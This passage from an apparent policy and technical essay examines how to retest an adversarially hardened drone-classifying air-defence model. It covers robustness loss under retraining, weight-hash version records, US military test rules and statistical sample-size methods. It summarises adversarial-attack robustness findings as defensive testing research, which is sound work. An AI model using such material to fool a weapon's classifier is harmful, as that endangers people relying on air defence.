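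A runtime monitor is software that checks the classifier in use and warns when an input looks unfamiliar or an output looks unreliable. Hardening may shift both the network's internal values and its confidence scores. A monitor that compares either with records from earlier tests could then warn about nearly everything, or miss the inputs it was meant to catch.

Tests of the camera's resolution or the airframe's vibration still apply after hardening, but if the hardened model uses a larger network, testers should measure processing time, power use and heat again. Recordings remain useful as long as the developers did not train or tune the hardened model on them. If the old classifier helped steer the camera, though, the recordings may lack vehicles that it ignored. And because the old model got all 2,995 acceptance presentations right, running the hardened model on the same recordings can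 reveal new errors but not errors that both models make.

### Recovering ordinary accuracy can remove robustness

If hardening makes the classifier fail too often on ordinary presentations, the developers may train it further on ordinary images. That changes the weights again, so the attack test results no longer apply to it either.

The new-error equation also holds for robust errors, meaning errors under attack. In the CIFAR-10 replacement described above, the robust error rate fell only from 40.90% to 40.65%. But on 5.45% of images, an attack succeeded against the new model when none had succeeded against the old one, so the reverse must have been true on another 5.70%.

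Angioni and colleagues also measured what further training does to a hardened model. They took ten cases in which a more accurate and more robust model replaced an older one, and used each of three methods to train the replacement for another 12 passes through the training data. The first, by Yan and colleagues, uses ordinary images and encourages the replacement to copy the older model's outputs where they were right. The second does the same with attacked images. The third, which Angioni and colleagues designed, uses attacked images and also encourages the replacement to stay close to how it was before the extra training. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

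| Further training | Clean accuracy | New ordinary errors | Robust accuracy | New failures under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | +4.62 | −1.58 | −15.14 | +11.05 |
| Attacked images | +2.59 | −1.12 | −4.38 | +2.16 |
| Attacked images, staying close to the replacement | +1.62 | −1.00 | −0.29 | −0.18 |

Training on ordinary images produced the best results on ordinary inputs and the worst under attack. In the most extreme case, error on ordinary images fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, while error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. In the mildest case, error under attack rose by 4.2 points. A team that checked only ordinary accuracy would have seen an improvement in all ten cases. The third method avoided most of the loss of robustness, but recovered only about a third as much ordinary accuracy. These figures come from one attack method and 2,000 small photographs, so they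 do not predict how much robustness an air-defence classifier would lose.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found a change in the same direction but is less direct evidence of its size. The paper started with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, removed parts of the network to shrink it, and then trained it further. Robustness deteriorated much faster than ordinary accuracy, and the extra training added another weakness. The same pattern appeared even when the extra training used attacked images.

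Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, measured robustness throughout training, not only at the end. They adapted a vision transformer to new image collections in seven ways, producing 231 models, and attacked them with a budget of 1. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after some 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached about 90%. Developers who trained until clean accuracy stopped improving would have passed the point of greatest robustness. On CIFAR-10, where the original training had already covered similar classes, robustness stayed fairly stable as accuracy gained its last two points. None of these models was hardened at the start, and the paper leaves hardened models to future work. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can reduce robustness,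 but not how much it would weaken a deliberate defence.

A further round of hardening can also weaken earlier protection. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), researchers hardened models against one attack and then trained them against another. For one pair of attacks, adding a penalty based on attacked inputs during the second round improved accuracy against the two together by 7.85%. A penalty based on random noise reduced this combined accuracy for many pairs. Developers who harden a classifier against a new threat should therefore retest it against the old one.

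Testers need to search for new attacks on each version of a model, as Angioni and colleagues did, rather than only replay stored ones, which were found by searching for weaknesses in different weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) measured how well attacks carry over between models that detect malicious files. Attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded 90% of the time against the model for which they were designed, but only 35% of the time against a separately trained copy. Testers who only replayed those attacks on the copy might have mistaken the lower success rate for better protection. The gap could be smaller for a further-trained model, which may share more weaknesses with its predecessor than a separately trained copy does.

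### Two claims about two different models

Suppose the air-defence programme has three sets of weights. Version A passed the acceptance test. Version B, the hardened model, passed an attack test. Version C, which the unit receives, is version B after more training on ordinary images. According to the safety file, the classifier fails on at most 1 in 1,000 ordinary presentations and withstands attacks within the agreed budget. The acceptance test supports the first claim only for version A, and the attack test supports the second only for version B, so neither test supports any claim about version C.

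*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and its research partners, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The air-defence argument is flawed because "the classifier" refers to more than one model. Both test reports may be accurate, but the programme cannot combine them because no single set of weights has passed both tests.

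Combining test results from before and after the extra training can be misleading. In the most extreme CIFAR-10 case, someone could report the clean error of 5.35% from after the training and the robust error of 40.65% from before it as if they described one model. The model with the 5.35% clean error had a robust error of 84.05%.

This mistake is easier to miss when separate teams do the testing. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks only for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical reliability. Both find the system acceptable, and neither notices that a manipulated input could make the robot move dangerously. In the air-defence programme, the reliability team and the attack team could each do their job properly without noticing that they had tested different weights.

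Good version records would reveal the mismatch. Every test report should include a hash of the weight file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. It should also record the alert threshold, the image-processing software and any compression used to fit the model onto its processor, since these can change the system's outputs even when the weights stay the same. Attack reports should also give the attack budget, the search method and its settings. A reviewer can then compare the versions in the two reports with the version installed in the unit. In this case the reviewer would find versions A, B and C, and could reject the argument without examining the statistics.

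A product name or training recipe is not a reliable substitute for the hash. Developers might retrain a model and keep its name. Seif and colleagues note that training results are hard to reproduce because the starting weights, the order of the data and even the versions of software libraries can affect them. Two teams that follow the same recipe may therefore produce different models.

### When a small update could keep the old evidence

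One reasonable objection to discarding so much evidence is that, if every update required a complete retest, developers might delay useful repairs and the unit might keep a classifier with a known weakness. The National Academies themselves want developers to be able to field updates on timescales that suit operations.

Other industries already make some allowance for replacements, and *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. Under the American 510(k) procedure, the maker of a new medical device can seek simplified approval by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. French railway law requires that a system be at least as safe after a change as it was before.

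Some updates to the air-defence system would easily meet such a standard. Changing how the console stores its logs, for example, would not alter the classifier's outputs, so the evidence about those outputs would still apply. Hardening is meant to change the outputs for some inputs, so the developers would have to show that it leaves the outputs for ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

Hardening can lower ordinary accuracy even when the training run is short or the perturbation budget is small, so neither condition shows that earlier accuracy results still apply. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that identify where a photograph was taken. After only three passes through the training data, plain adversarial training had reduced how often the best match for an ordinary photograph was correct, by 9.5 percentage points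 in one model and 6.9 in the other. A gentler method reduced it by 2.2 and 1.4 points after the same three passes. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), hardening a model while adapting it to a new task reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary adaptation, even with a perturbation budget of 1. The size of the loss depended more on the task than on the choice of network.

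The disagreement rate, the share of ordinary inputs on which the two versions give different outputs, is a more useful measure. Testers can measure this rate on recordings without knowing the correct labels. If they compare labels, every new error is also a disagreement, so the rate of new errors cannot exceed the disagreement rate. They would still need to compare scores separately, because a lower score can remove an alert even when the label stays the same.

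The old result must also leave room for new errors, because the new failure probability is at most the old one plus the rate of new errors. The 2,995-trial test puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the old failure probability. That is the most the buyer accepts, so the test leaves no room for new errors. If stronger evidence had shown that the old model failed on at most 0.05% of presentations, the developers could aim to show that new errors added no more than another 0.05 percentage points. Both figures would have to refer to the same operational profile, and the buyer would need enough confidence in the two together. The developers would also have to check rare but important types separately, because the old and new models could disagree on most fixed-wing drones even if their overall disagreement rate was low.

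These measurements are needed even if the assessor believes the new version is better overall. Littlewood and colleagues show that even an assessor who is certain that new software is more reliable will make over-optimistic predictions by starting from the old software's record. The case for relying on the old record is weaker still for a hardened classifier, which is meant to be better under attack, but which evidence from image benchmarks suggests will usually be worse on ordinary inputs.

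## What do military rules require when an accepted model is retrained?

American military rules require new testing after developers change a weapon system, but leave the amount to officials and programme managers. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for weapons that find, select or engage targets with some degree of autonomy. The department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) adds procedures for testing AI-enabled systems in realistic conditions. Newer orders press the department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) to field such systems faster.

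The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the order to June 5, 2026, so the update was due by September 3. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so a programme should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording.

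### Which rules cover the air-defence classifier?

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may identify potential targets and point them out to operators, as long as the operators keep control over which ones to engage. The air-defence system fits this description, because the classifier labels an object and a person decides whether to fire.

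Most autonomous systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt from that review, but the directive's testing section applies to both kinds, however the department buys them. The hardened classifier therefore needs testing but not senior approval under the directive.

The exemptions also cover some systems that fire without an operator choosing the target. A supervised system that defends a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks is exempt if it engages only equipment, such as drones. An air-defence unit could therefore let the classifier's label directly trigger an engagement, with an operator able to intervene, without needing the senior review. An ordinary classification error would matter much more there.

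The directive applies only to weapon systems, so if a buyer treated the classifier as a separate information service that feeds several units, someone could argue that the directive does not cover it. CSIS proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, new weights for the classifier would more clearly be a change to a weapon.

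### What testing does a change require?

The directive's main rule on changes applies after initial operational test and evaluation, a trial of the whole system in realistic conditions. From then on, "any further changes to the system" must undergo "appropriate" verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must use the best methods available to the department, and automated tools wherever feasible.

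The word "any" is broad enough to cover a retrained model. "Critical safety features" is harder to apply because the directive's glossary does not define it. A programme might count recognising airliners as a safety feature but not recognising birds. An increase in errors on birds would then fall outside the retest's stated purpose, even though the buyer's limit of 1 in 1,000 includes those errors.

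The directive is more specific about operating states, which it defines as variables that reflect the status of the system. Each new or revised state must undergo "appropriate and tailored" additional testing. If developers change which states the system can move between, the whole system may need another operational test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing for the department, decides when these rules apply.

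Such rules suit conventional software with distinct states. The air-defence system might have one state for searching, one for tracking and one for alerting the operator. Hardened weights could make it alert the operator to the wrong objects without adding a state or a new path between states. The table applies the directive's wording to four possible changes.

| Change to the air-defence system | New or revised operating state? | Senior review? |
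|---|---|---|
| Hardened weights, same labels | Probably not | No |
| Lower alert threshold | Probably not | No |
| New "uncertain" label that starts a radar check | Probably | No |
| New mode that engages targets without an operator's choice | Yes | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

A reviewer could read the first two rows more broadly. If a state counts as "revised" when the system's behaviour in it has changed, the hardened classifier would need tailored tests in every state that uses its labels. The wording allows either interpretation, so a programme that wants to avoid the dispute has to specify one in its own test plan.

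The directive also requires monitoring to identify changes that call for more testing. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the changed system will still avoid "unintended engagements" and that outsiders still cannot interfere with it. These goals roughly match the natural-reliability claim and the adversarial claim, respectively, so testing a hardened model only against attacks would not be enough.

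The match is only rough because an unintended engagement means using force against something commanders did not intend to attack. A bird labelled as a hostile drone counts only if the unit fires at it, and a hostile drone labelled as a bird does not count. The directive's definition of failure is wider, but it lists software errors together with spoofing and decoys. If a programme reported a single failure rate on this basis, ordinary errors could rise without the rate rising, because successful attacks on the model had fallen.

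Commanders also have a duty to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their testing. In the earlier example, the unit received version C of the classifier, which neither the acceptance test nor the attack test had covered. The unit's commander would have good reason to ask for a test of that version.

### Can hardening reopen an earlier approval?

An autonomous system that has passed the senior review may need another after it is modified. The directive lists the changes that can lead to a new review, including changes to the system's algorithms and to the countermeasures expected from an adversary. A new review is needed only if the new version differs substantially from the approved one in a way that the earlier approval doesn't cover.

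Adversarial training could involve both kinds of change, but the directive does not define "algorithm". The manual defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining a classifier in the same way on more images uses the same algorithm and produces a new model. Adversarial training uses a different process, so it arguably changes the algorithm as well. A reviewer could reply that only the fielded classifier matters, and that it performs the same kind of calculation as before with different numbers.

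Whether the expected countermeasures have changed depends on what the earlier approval covered. If officials assumed that an enemy would use decoys, and developers later harden the classifier against patterns painted on drones, the expected countermeasures have changed and a new review may be necessary. If the approved threat model already included painted patterns, the hardening probably falls within its scope. A programme can make this easier to judge by including the threat model in its first request for approval.

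In an urgent case, a senior official can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

### How does the test manual deal with new versions?

The manual deals more directly with machine learning. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers the air-defence classifier. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the military language models whose refusals FitzGerald and colleagues measured. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the department has already added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its generative AI platform.

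The manual requires testing of the systems it covers to keep pace with model development and to continue after fielding. Test planners must also consider that several training runs on the same data may produce different models. If the developers harden the classifier twice with the same procedure and a test team accepts one of the resulting models, the other still needs its own test.

Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the model, and identify the "testing, regression, and validation processes" that follow. They must also track versions of the data and the model, and explain how any changes in performance relate to earlier tests. A programme that followed these rules would have noticed that versions A, B and C had different test records. The manual includes attack testing in live fire testing, which must cover evasion, a deliberate attempt to deceive the model.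 Ordinary effectiveness is tested separately, in operational testing, so the programme needs the version records to show that both tests covered the same weights.

Program managers must set the criteria that trigger new operational or live fire tests after fielding, but the manual does not specify them. A programme could require a test after any change to the weights, or only when clean accuracy falls by at least one percentage point. The second rule would be far too loose for the air-defence classifier.

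The manual also names differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar systems and treats differences as signs of a fault. Testers could use it to measure how often the old and hardened classifiers disagree. Since the old one failed on at most 0.1% of presentations, a disagreement rate of 1% would mean that the hardened one was wrong on at least 0.9%. This comparison can show, before anyone collects new data, that a retrained model has failed the requirement.

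### The test set that developers may not see

The manual separates data into four sets. Developers use the training set to fit the model's weights and the validation set to choose settings such as how long to train. They share a test set with the testers, so that both groups evaluate the finished model consistently. An independent test set has no examples in common with the other three, and the testers must withhold it from the developers.

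Withholding the test data prevents developers from fitting the model to the test, either deliberately or by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. This protection weakens if testers reuse the same data and report the results after each retraining, because developers can then choose changes that improve the score. Testers must have access to the training data, which lets them check whether it overlaps with the test data.

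The manual requires the independent set to represent operational conditions, include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. The set may also contain synthetic data. These additions help testers find weaknesses, but they make the set unsuitable for the zero-failure calculation, which needs inputs drawn at random from the operational profile.

Suppose the testers hold back 6,000 presentations. They draw 3,000 at random from the profile and choose the other 3,000 to cover fog, unusual drones and damaged images. If the hardened classifier makes ten errors, all in the second group, it still passes the buyer's test. If the testers had not recorded which presentations belonged to which group, they could report only an overall error rate of 1 in 600, which does not measure performance in ordinary use or under any particular hazard. They should mark the random sample in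 advance and calculate its result separately.

Under the manual, the independent set should grow and cover operational conditions "with statistical significance", but the manual gives no sample size, error limit or confidence level. A large collection of difficult images could satisfy much of this wording without providing enough evidence for the natural-reliability claim.

### Would full retesting make updates too slow?

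How long the unit must keep a classifier with a known weakness depends partly on how fast testers can collect data. If the unit's sensor recorded 100 independent presentations a day, collecting 2,995 new ones would take 30 days. If the enemy's methods changed every two weeks, the developers would need to issue each new version before testers had finished with the previous one. Old recordings could shorten the wait, but they may not show the latest drones or conditions.

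The directive requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms on new input data. For systems that need senior approval, officials must also verify before fielding that developers can correct unintended behaviour in good time. The corrected version must still be tested.

Recent policy puts more weight on avoiding delay. In a memorandum, the White House blames previous administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI, and orders national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. The memorandum still requires rigorous testing to assure the reliability and integrity of AI systems.

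In a memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth applies the argument to counter-drone systems, which include the air-defence example. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that he signed it on September 28, 2026. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers must issue interim or conditional approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. If they don't act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

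The memorandum also requires approvers to use relevant earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions, according to the department's release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

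Whether reviewers can repeat the safety review for a hardened model depends largely on the meaning of "configuration". If the configuration includes the weight file, the hardened classifier is a new configuration and the ban on repeat reviews does not apply. If it includes only the product and its hardware, reviewers would have to identify a new risk before repeating the review. The most likely new risk is new errors on ordinary inputs, which nobody can measure without testing the new weights. Programmes can avoid this circular requirement by including the weight file's hash in the configuration record.

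*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on November 10 that Hegseth had issued a corrected version of what appears to be the same memorandum, so these details may have changed.

### Would fast updates outrun the evidence?

Commanders can weigh delay against risk only if they have an estimate of both. How much hardening helps under attack may be well documented, while its effect on ordinary inputs is unknown.

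Suppose the classifier handles 10,000 presentations a month, and an enemy has altered 50 of them to fool it. The old version fails on 45 of the altered presentations and about 5 of the other 9,950, for a total of about 50 failures. The hardened version fails on only 20 of the altered ones. If it also fails on 0.1% of the others, that adds about 10 failures, and the total falls to about 30. If it fails on 1.05% of the others, that adds about 104, and the total rises to about 124.

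Missed drones and false alarms are not equally serious, so a real decision would have to weigh one against the other. An attack test alone still cannot justify an urgent update, because in the example the same gain in robustness makes the unit better off in one case and probably worse off in the other. Only a test on ordinary presentations can distinguish the two cases.

An interim approval could be a reasonable compromise if the ordinary test has already ruled out a large loss. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes only about 300 random presentations without a failure. In the example, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 ordinary failures a month. An approver might accept that for a few weeks during a heavy attack, while testers complete the remaining trials, but probably not in a quiet period.

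### Who has the capacity to retest?

Faster updates mean more versions to examine, and the central test office has fewer people to oversee testing. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to reduce the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. The order did not directly reduce staff at the services' own test agencies, which carry out most operational tests. But under the directive, the director decides how changed systems should be tested, and a smaller office can examine fewer of those decisions closely.

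Other changes may move testing closer to the organisations that field the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 30, 2026 memorandum that prepares for a new autonomous warfare command. The office leading the project will develop a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A joint task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests.

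This arrangement could make retesting faster, because the people who see new attacks would also control some of the test resources. It also gives the organisation that wants to deploy an update more influence over the evidence for it. The withheld test set offers some protection if someone outside the development team controls it and can refuse to approve a model that fails. The available accounts do not show how many retests the new bodies could conduct, so it is too early to say whether they will make up for the smaller central office.

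### Does any rule set the amount of retesting?

None of the three documents (the directive, the manual and the White House memorandum) specifies how many new trials a hardened model needs, or sets a maximum failure probability or confidence level for a retrained model. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, similarly reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires tests of AI, but terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" leave their extent open.

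The department has good reason not to set one number for every system, because a model that predicts when a lorry needs repair can tolerate more errors than one that identifies targets. It can still require each programme to choose a number and justify it. The directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The manual bases the scope of testing on an assessment of risk to the mission.

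More detailed methods may follow. The White House gave officials 120 days, or until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, including methods for sustaining high-security systems. These need review before publication, and some may remain classified. Programmes could use a standard method to calculate a sample size, but each buyer would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

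Better version records are also becoming more common, but some models that need them still lack them. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, effective September 8, 2026, that requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test software. The instruction concerns AI as a programming tool, so it would not necessarily require a record of the weights inside a weapon's classifier.

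For now, the buyer of the air-defence classifier has to put the retesting requirement in the contract. The contract could build on the White House memorandum, which requires agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It could define any change to the weight file as a material modification and make approval depend on an ordinary acceptance test and an attack test of the exact file the company intends to deliver.

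## How many new trials does a hardened model need?

The simplest approach is to give the hardened model as many new trials as the old one needed. If the buyer still wants 95% confidence that the air-defence classifier fails on at most 1 in 1,000 ordinary presentations, the hardened version must classify 2,995 new ones without a failure. Repeating the full test requires no assumptions about the old model or how hardening changed it. Smaller tests exist, but each relies on an extra assumption that the programme must be able to defend.

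### Repeating the whole test

A good model can easily fail the full repeat. If its true failure probability is 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, it has a 55% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. If hardening doubles that probability to 0.04%, still well within the limit, the chance falls to 30%.

Testers can reject fewer good models by allowing a failure or two and running more trials. A model with failure probability p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and fails exactly one with probability n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. To allow one failure, testers need 4,742 trials, the smallest n for which these two probabilities add up to at most 5% when p is 0.001.

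| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at 0.02% | Chance at 0.04% | Chance at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% | 30% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 75% | 43% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 87% | 54% | 39% |

All three plans give a model that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 presentations a 5% chance of passing, so the buyer's protection is the same. But they differ in length, taking about 30, 47 and 63 days at 100 independent presentations a day.

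The testers have to choose a plan before they start. Suppose they run 2,995 trials, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 4,742, hoping for no more failures. A model at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Replaying the old recordings

The testers still have the 2,995 recorded presentations and their correct labels. Running the hardened model on them costs very little and is a good way to reject a bad model early. If hardening introduced new errors on 0.2% of presentations, the model would have only about a 0.25% chance of making no new errors on the recordings.

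Passing the replay is weaker evidence. A recording counts as a fresh trial only if it influenced neither the model's training nor its selection. The programme kept the old model, from which hardening started, after it had got every acceptance recording right, so those recordings influenced selection even if the developers never saw them. Suppose both versions fail on the same 0.15% of inputs. The old model had about a 1% chance of passing its acceptance test, but if it did pass, the hardened model is certain to pass the replay. A new sample of the same size would include at least one failure about 99% of the time. Recordings that the testers held back from the original test do not have this weakness.

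The replay is even less reliable if the developers choose among several hardened versions. If they produce 20 versions with unrelated errors, each with a new-error rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets every recording right. Delivering that version would make the replay look like a success.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes two ways to keep a test set usable. The evaluators can require the developers to hand over the model so that the evaluators can run it, or they can send the developers the inputs without labels and score the answers. The first is safer for a hardened model because robust self-training, one of the methods for recovering lost accuracy, learns from unlabelled inputs. Developers who hold the test images could therefore train on them without the labels.

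Replay is also unreliable when the model's output changes what happens next. Suppose the camera zooms in whenever the classifier labels a distant speck as a possible drone. The recordings then contain close-ups triggered by the old model's labels. The hardened model might have labelled the same speck as a bird, and the camera would not have zoomed in. In the replay, the hardened model receives the close-up anyway and probably gets the label right. For presentations like these, testers need live trials, a simulator in which the camera responds to the model, or recordings from a second camera whose view stayed fixed.

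### Comparing both models on new inputs

A programme may have plenty of new recordings but no quick way to label them. Confirming that a distant speck was a gull could take a second sensor or an observer who watched it land. Testers can reduce this work with a paired comparison, in which they run both models on the same new inputs and establish the correct label only where the outputs differ. Where the outputs agree, the models are both right or both wrong, so the label can't change which model scores higher.

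The classical way to analyse such results is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Testers count b new errors and c repaired errors. If the two models were equally accurate, each of these b + c inputs would be as likely to be a new error as a repair, like the toss of a fair coin. With large counts, testers calculate

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and conclude that the accuracies differ if the result is above 3.84, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

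In the earlier example of 10,000 recorded inputs, with 200 new errors and 150 repairs, the result is 2,500 / 350, or 7.1, so the hardened model really is less accurate. A tester who treated the error rates of 4.0% and 4.5% as coming from separate samples would have missed this, because the difference is then only 1.75 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

McNemar's test is still a poor basis for accepting a model, because a real difference may not be statistically significant when there are few errors. Suppose the hardened air-defence classifier makes five new errors on 2,995 inputs and repairs none. With counts this small, testers use the coin-toss probabilities directly, and five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time. The difference is therefore not significant at the 5% level, although five errors in 2,995 is a rate of 0.17%, well above the buyer's limit.

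A non-inferiority test shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The buyer sets a margin, the largest acceptable increase in failure probability, and the developer must show that the real increase is smaller. If there is too little data to show this, the buyer rejects the model instead of accepting it.

For the air-defence classifier, the margin is how far below the 0.1% limit the old test showed the error rate to be. The 2,995-trial acceptance test showed only that the rate was within the limit, so the margin is zero. A retest would then have to show that the hardened model makes no new errors at all, which no number of trials can do.

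A bound of 0.05% on the old model's failure rate, which takes 5,990 trials without a failure, would leave a margin of 0.05 percentage points for new errors. Showing that new errors stay within that margin takes 5,990 paired inputs without a new error. Each bound then has 95% confidence, but this guarantees only 90% confidence in the sum of the two. To reach 95% overall, the programme could set each bound at 97.5% confidence, which takes 7,376 trials of the old model without a failure and 7,376 paired inputs without a new error.

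So the paired test needs at least twice as many new inputs as the full repeat, but far fewer labels, because testers label only the inputs on which the two models disagree. An old model that fails on at most 0.05% of inputs would make at most about three errors in 5,990 presentations, and a hardened model with no new errors could disagree with it on only about that many. Testers would then have to identify the correct answer for a handful of presentations instead of 2,995. This makes the paired test useful when recordings are plentiful and identification is slow. It is a poor choice if testers collect 100 presentations a day, because collecting the inputs would take 60 days instead of 30.

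Paired testing also misses errors that both classifiers share. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that comparing versions of a system reveals a fault only if at least one version gives a different output. Only the old bound covers these shared errors, and it applies to the operational profile of the old test. If the enemy introduces a new drone that both versions label as a bird, the comparison will not reveal the error.

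### Published methods for saving labels

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests a machine learning model automatically after every change, as is standard practice in software engineering. The system calculates how many test inputs a team needs to check conditions such as "the new model is at least as accurate as the old one".

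Without any information about how the models differ, estimating one model's accuracy to within ε, with a probability δ of being wrong, takes ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) labels. (Here ε is the error tolerance, not the perturbation budget.) For a tolerance of one percentage point and a δ of 0.0001, that is about 46,000. If the old and new models disagree on at most a share p of inputs, the difference in their accuracy varies much less from sample to sample, and the number of inputs falls to

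n = ln(4/δ) / (p · h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) − u

Testers need to label only the share p of these inputs. With p at 10% and the same tolerance, the formula gives about 21,900 inputs, of which 2,188 need labels. Renggli and colleagues estimate that a person who takes five seconds per label could finish in about three hours.

The smallest tolerance in their tables is one percentage point, ten times the buyer's entire limit. For a tolerance of 0.05 points at 95% confidence, the basic formula requires about 6 million labels. If the two versions of the air-defence classifier disagree on at most 0.1% of inputs, the improved formula requires about 40,500 inputs but only about 41 labels. This is almost seven times the 5,990 inputs in the failure-free plan, because the formula covers any mixture of new errors and repairs and requires a close estimate of the difference, while the failure-free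 plan accepts only one result.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a more recent method that lets testers check the results as often as they like. Its confidence limits stay valid whenever the testers stop, so they can extend a test halfway through without invalidating the limits. The method first measures the disagreement rate on unlabelled inputs. If the upper confidence limit on that rate is below the margin, the testers can accept the update without labelling anything. Otherwise, they label a random selection of the disagreements and weight each one to correct for its chance of being selected.

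Balachandran tried this on 785 pairs of old and new models, with a margin of one percentage point in most of the tests. In the main set of tests, 56% of the runs on acceptable updates needed no labels. For acceptable updates with disagreement rates above the margin, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when testers labelled every input. Testers must choose what to label without knowing the outcome. If an air-defence unit investigated only the disagreements that operators had complained about, the estimate would be biased.

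A hardened model would probably allow smaller savings than these. The updates included retraining with a different random start, compressing the weights and training on partly wrong labels, but not adversarial training. For each harmless type of update, the median disagreement rate was at most 0.05%. Given the accuracy losses on image benchmarks, a hardened classifier would usually disagree with its predecessor far more often, so testers could rarely accept it without labels.

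The method's theory does show how much pairing helps with a less accurate model, whose old errors are common enough to offset some new ones. Suppose the two versions disagree on 1% of inputs and the buyer's margin is 0.05 points. Balachandran's lower bounds imply that, in the hardest cases, testers who look for disagreements before labeling need on average at least 212 labels to accept a harmless update, while testers who don't need at least 21,200.

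Labelling the inputs on which models disagree can show which model is more accurate, but may not show which is better on other measures. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) reports on 108 test conditions in which the researchers labelled every input where at least two candidate models disagreed, about 21% of inputs on average. This identified the most accurate model in all 108 conditions, but never the best model on a measure that also depends on confidence scores.

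The same problem affects F1, a common score that combines how many of a model's alerts are right with how many real targets it finds. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of them real targets. Two models disagree on three items, one of which is a target. If both models missed the other three targets, the first model's F1 score is 0.20 and the second's is 0. If both found them, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.86, so the ranking reverses. The researchers can calculate when labels on the disagreements are enough to rank the models, but their guarantee covers only the inputs in the test, not future ones.

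The air-defence testers can avoid both difficulties. If they treat the alert as part of the output, a drone that keeps its label but drops below the 0.90 threshold counts as a disagreement, so they will check it. They can also count misses and false alarms separately, each as a share of all presentations. Inputs on which the two versions agree add equally to each version's totals, so the testers need to label only the disagreements to work out how each total has changed.

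### Several rounds of hardening

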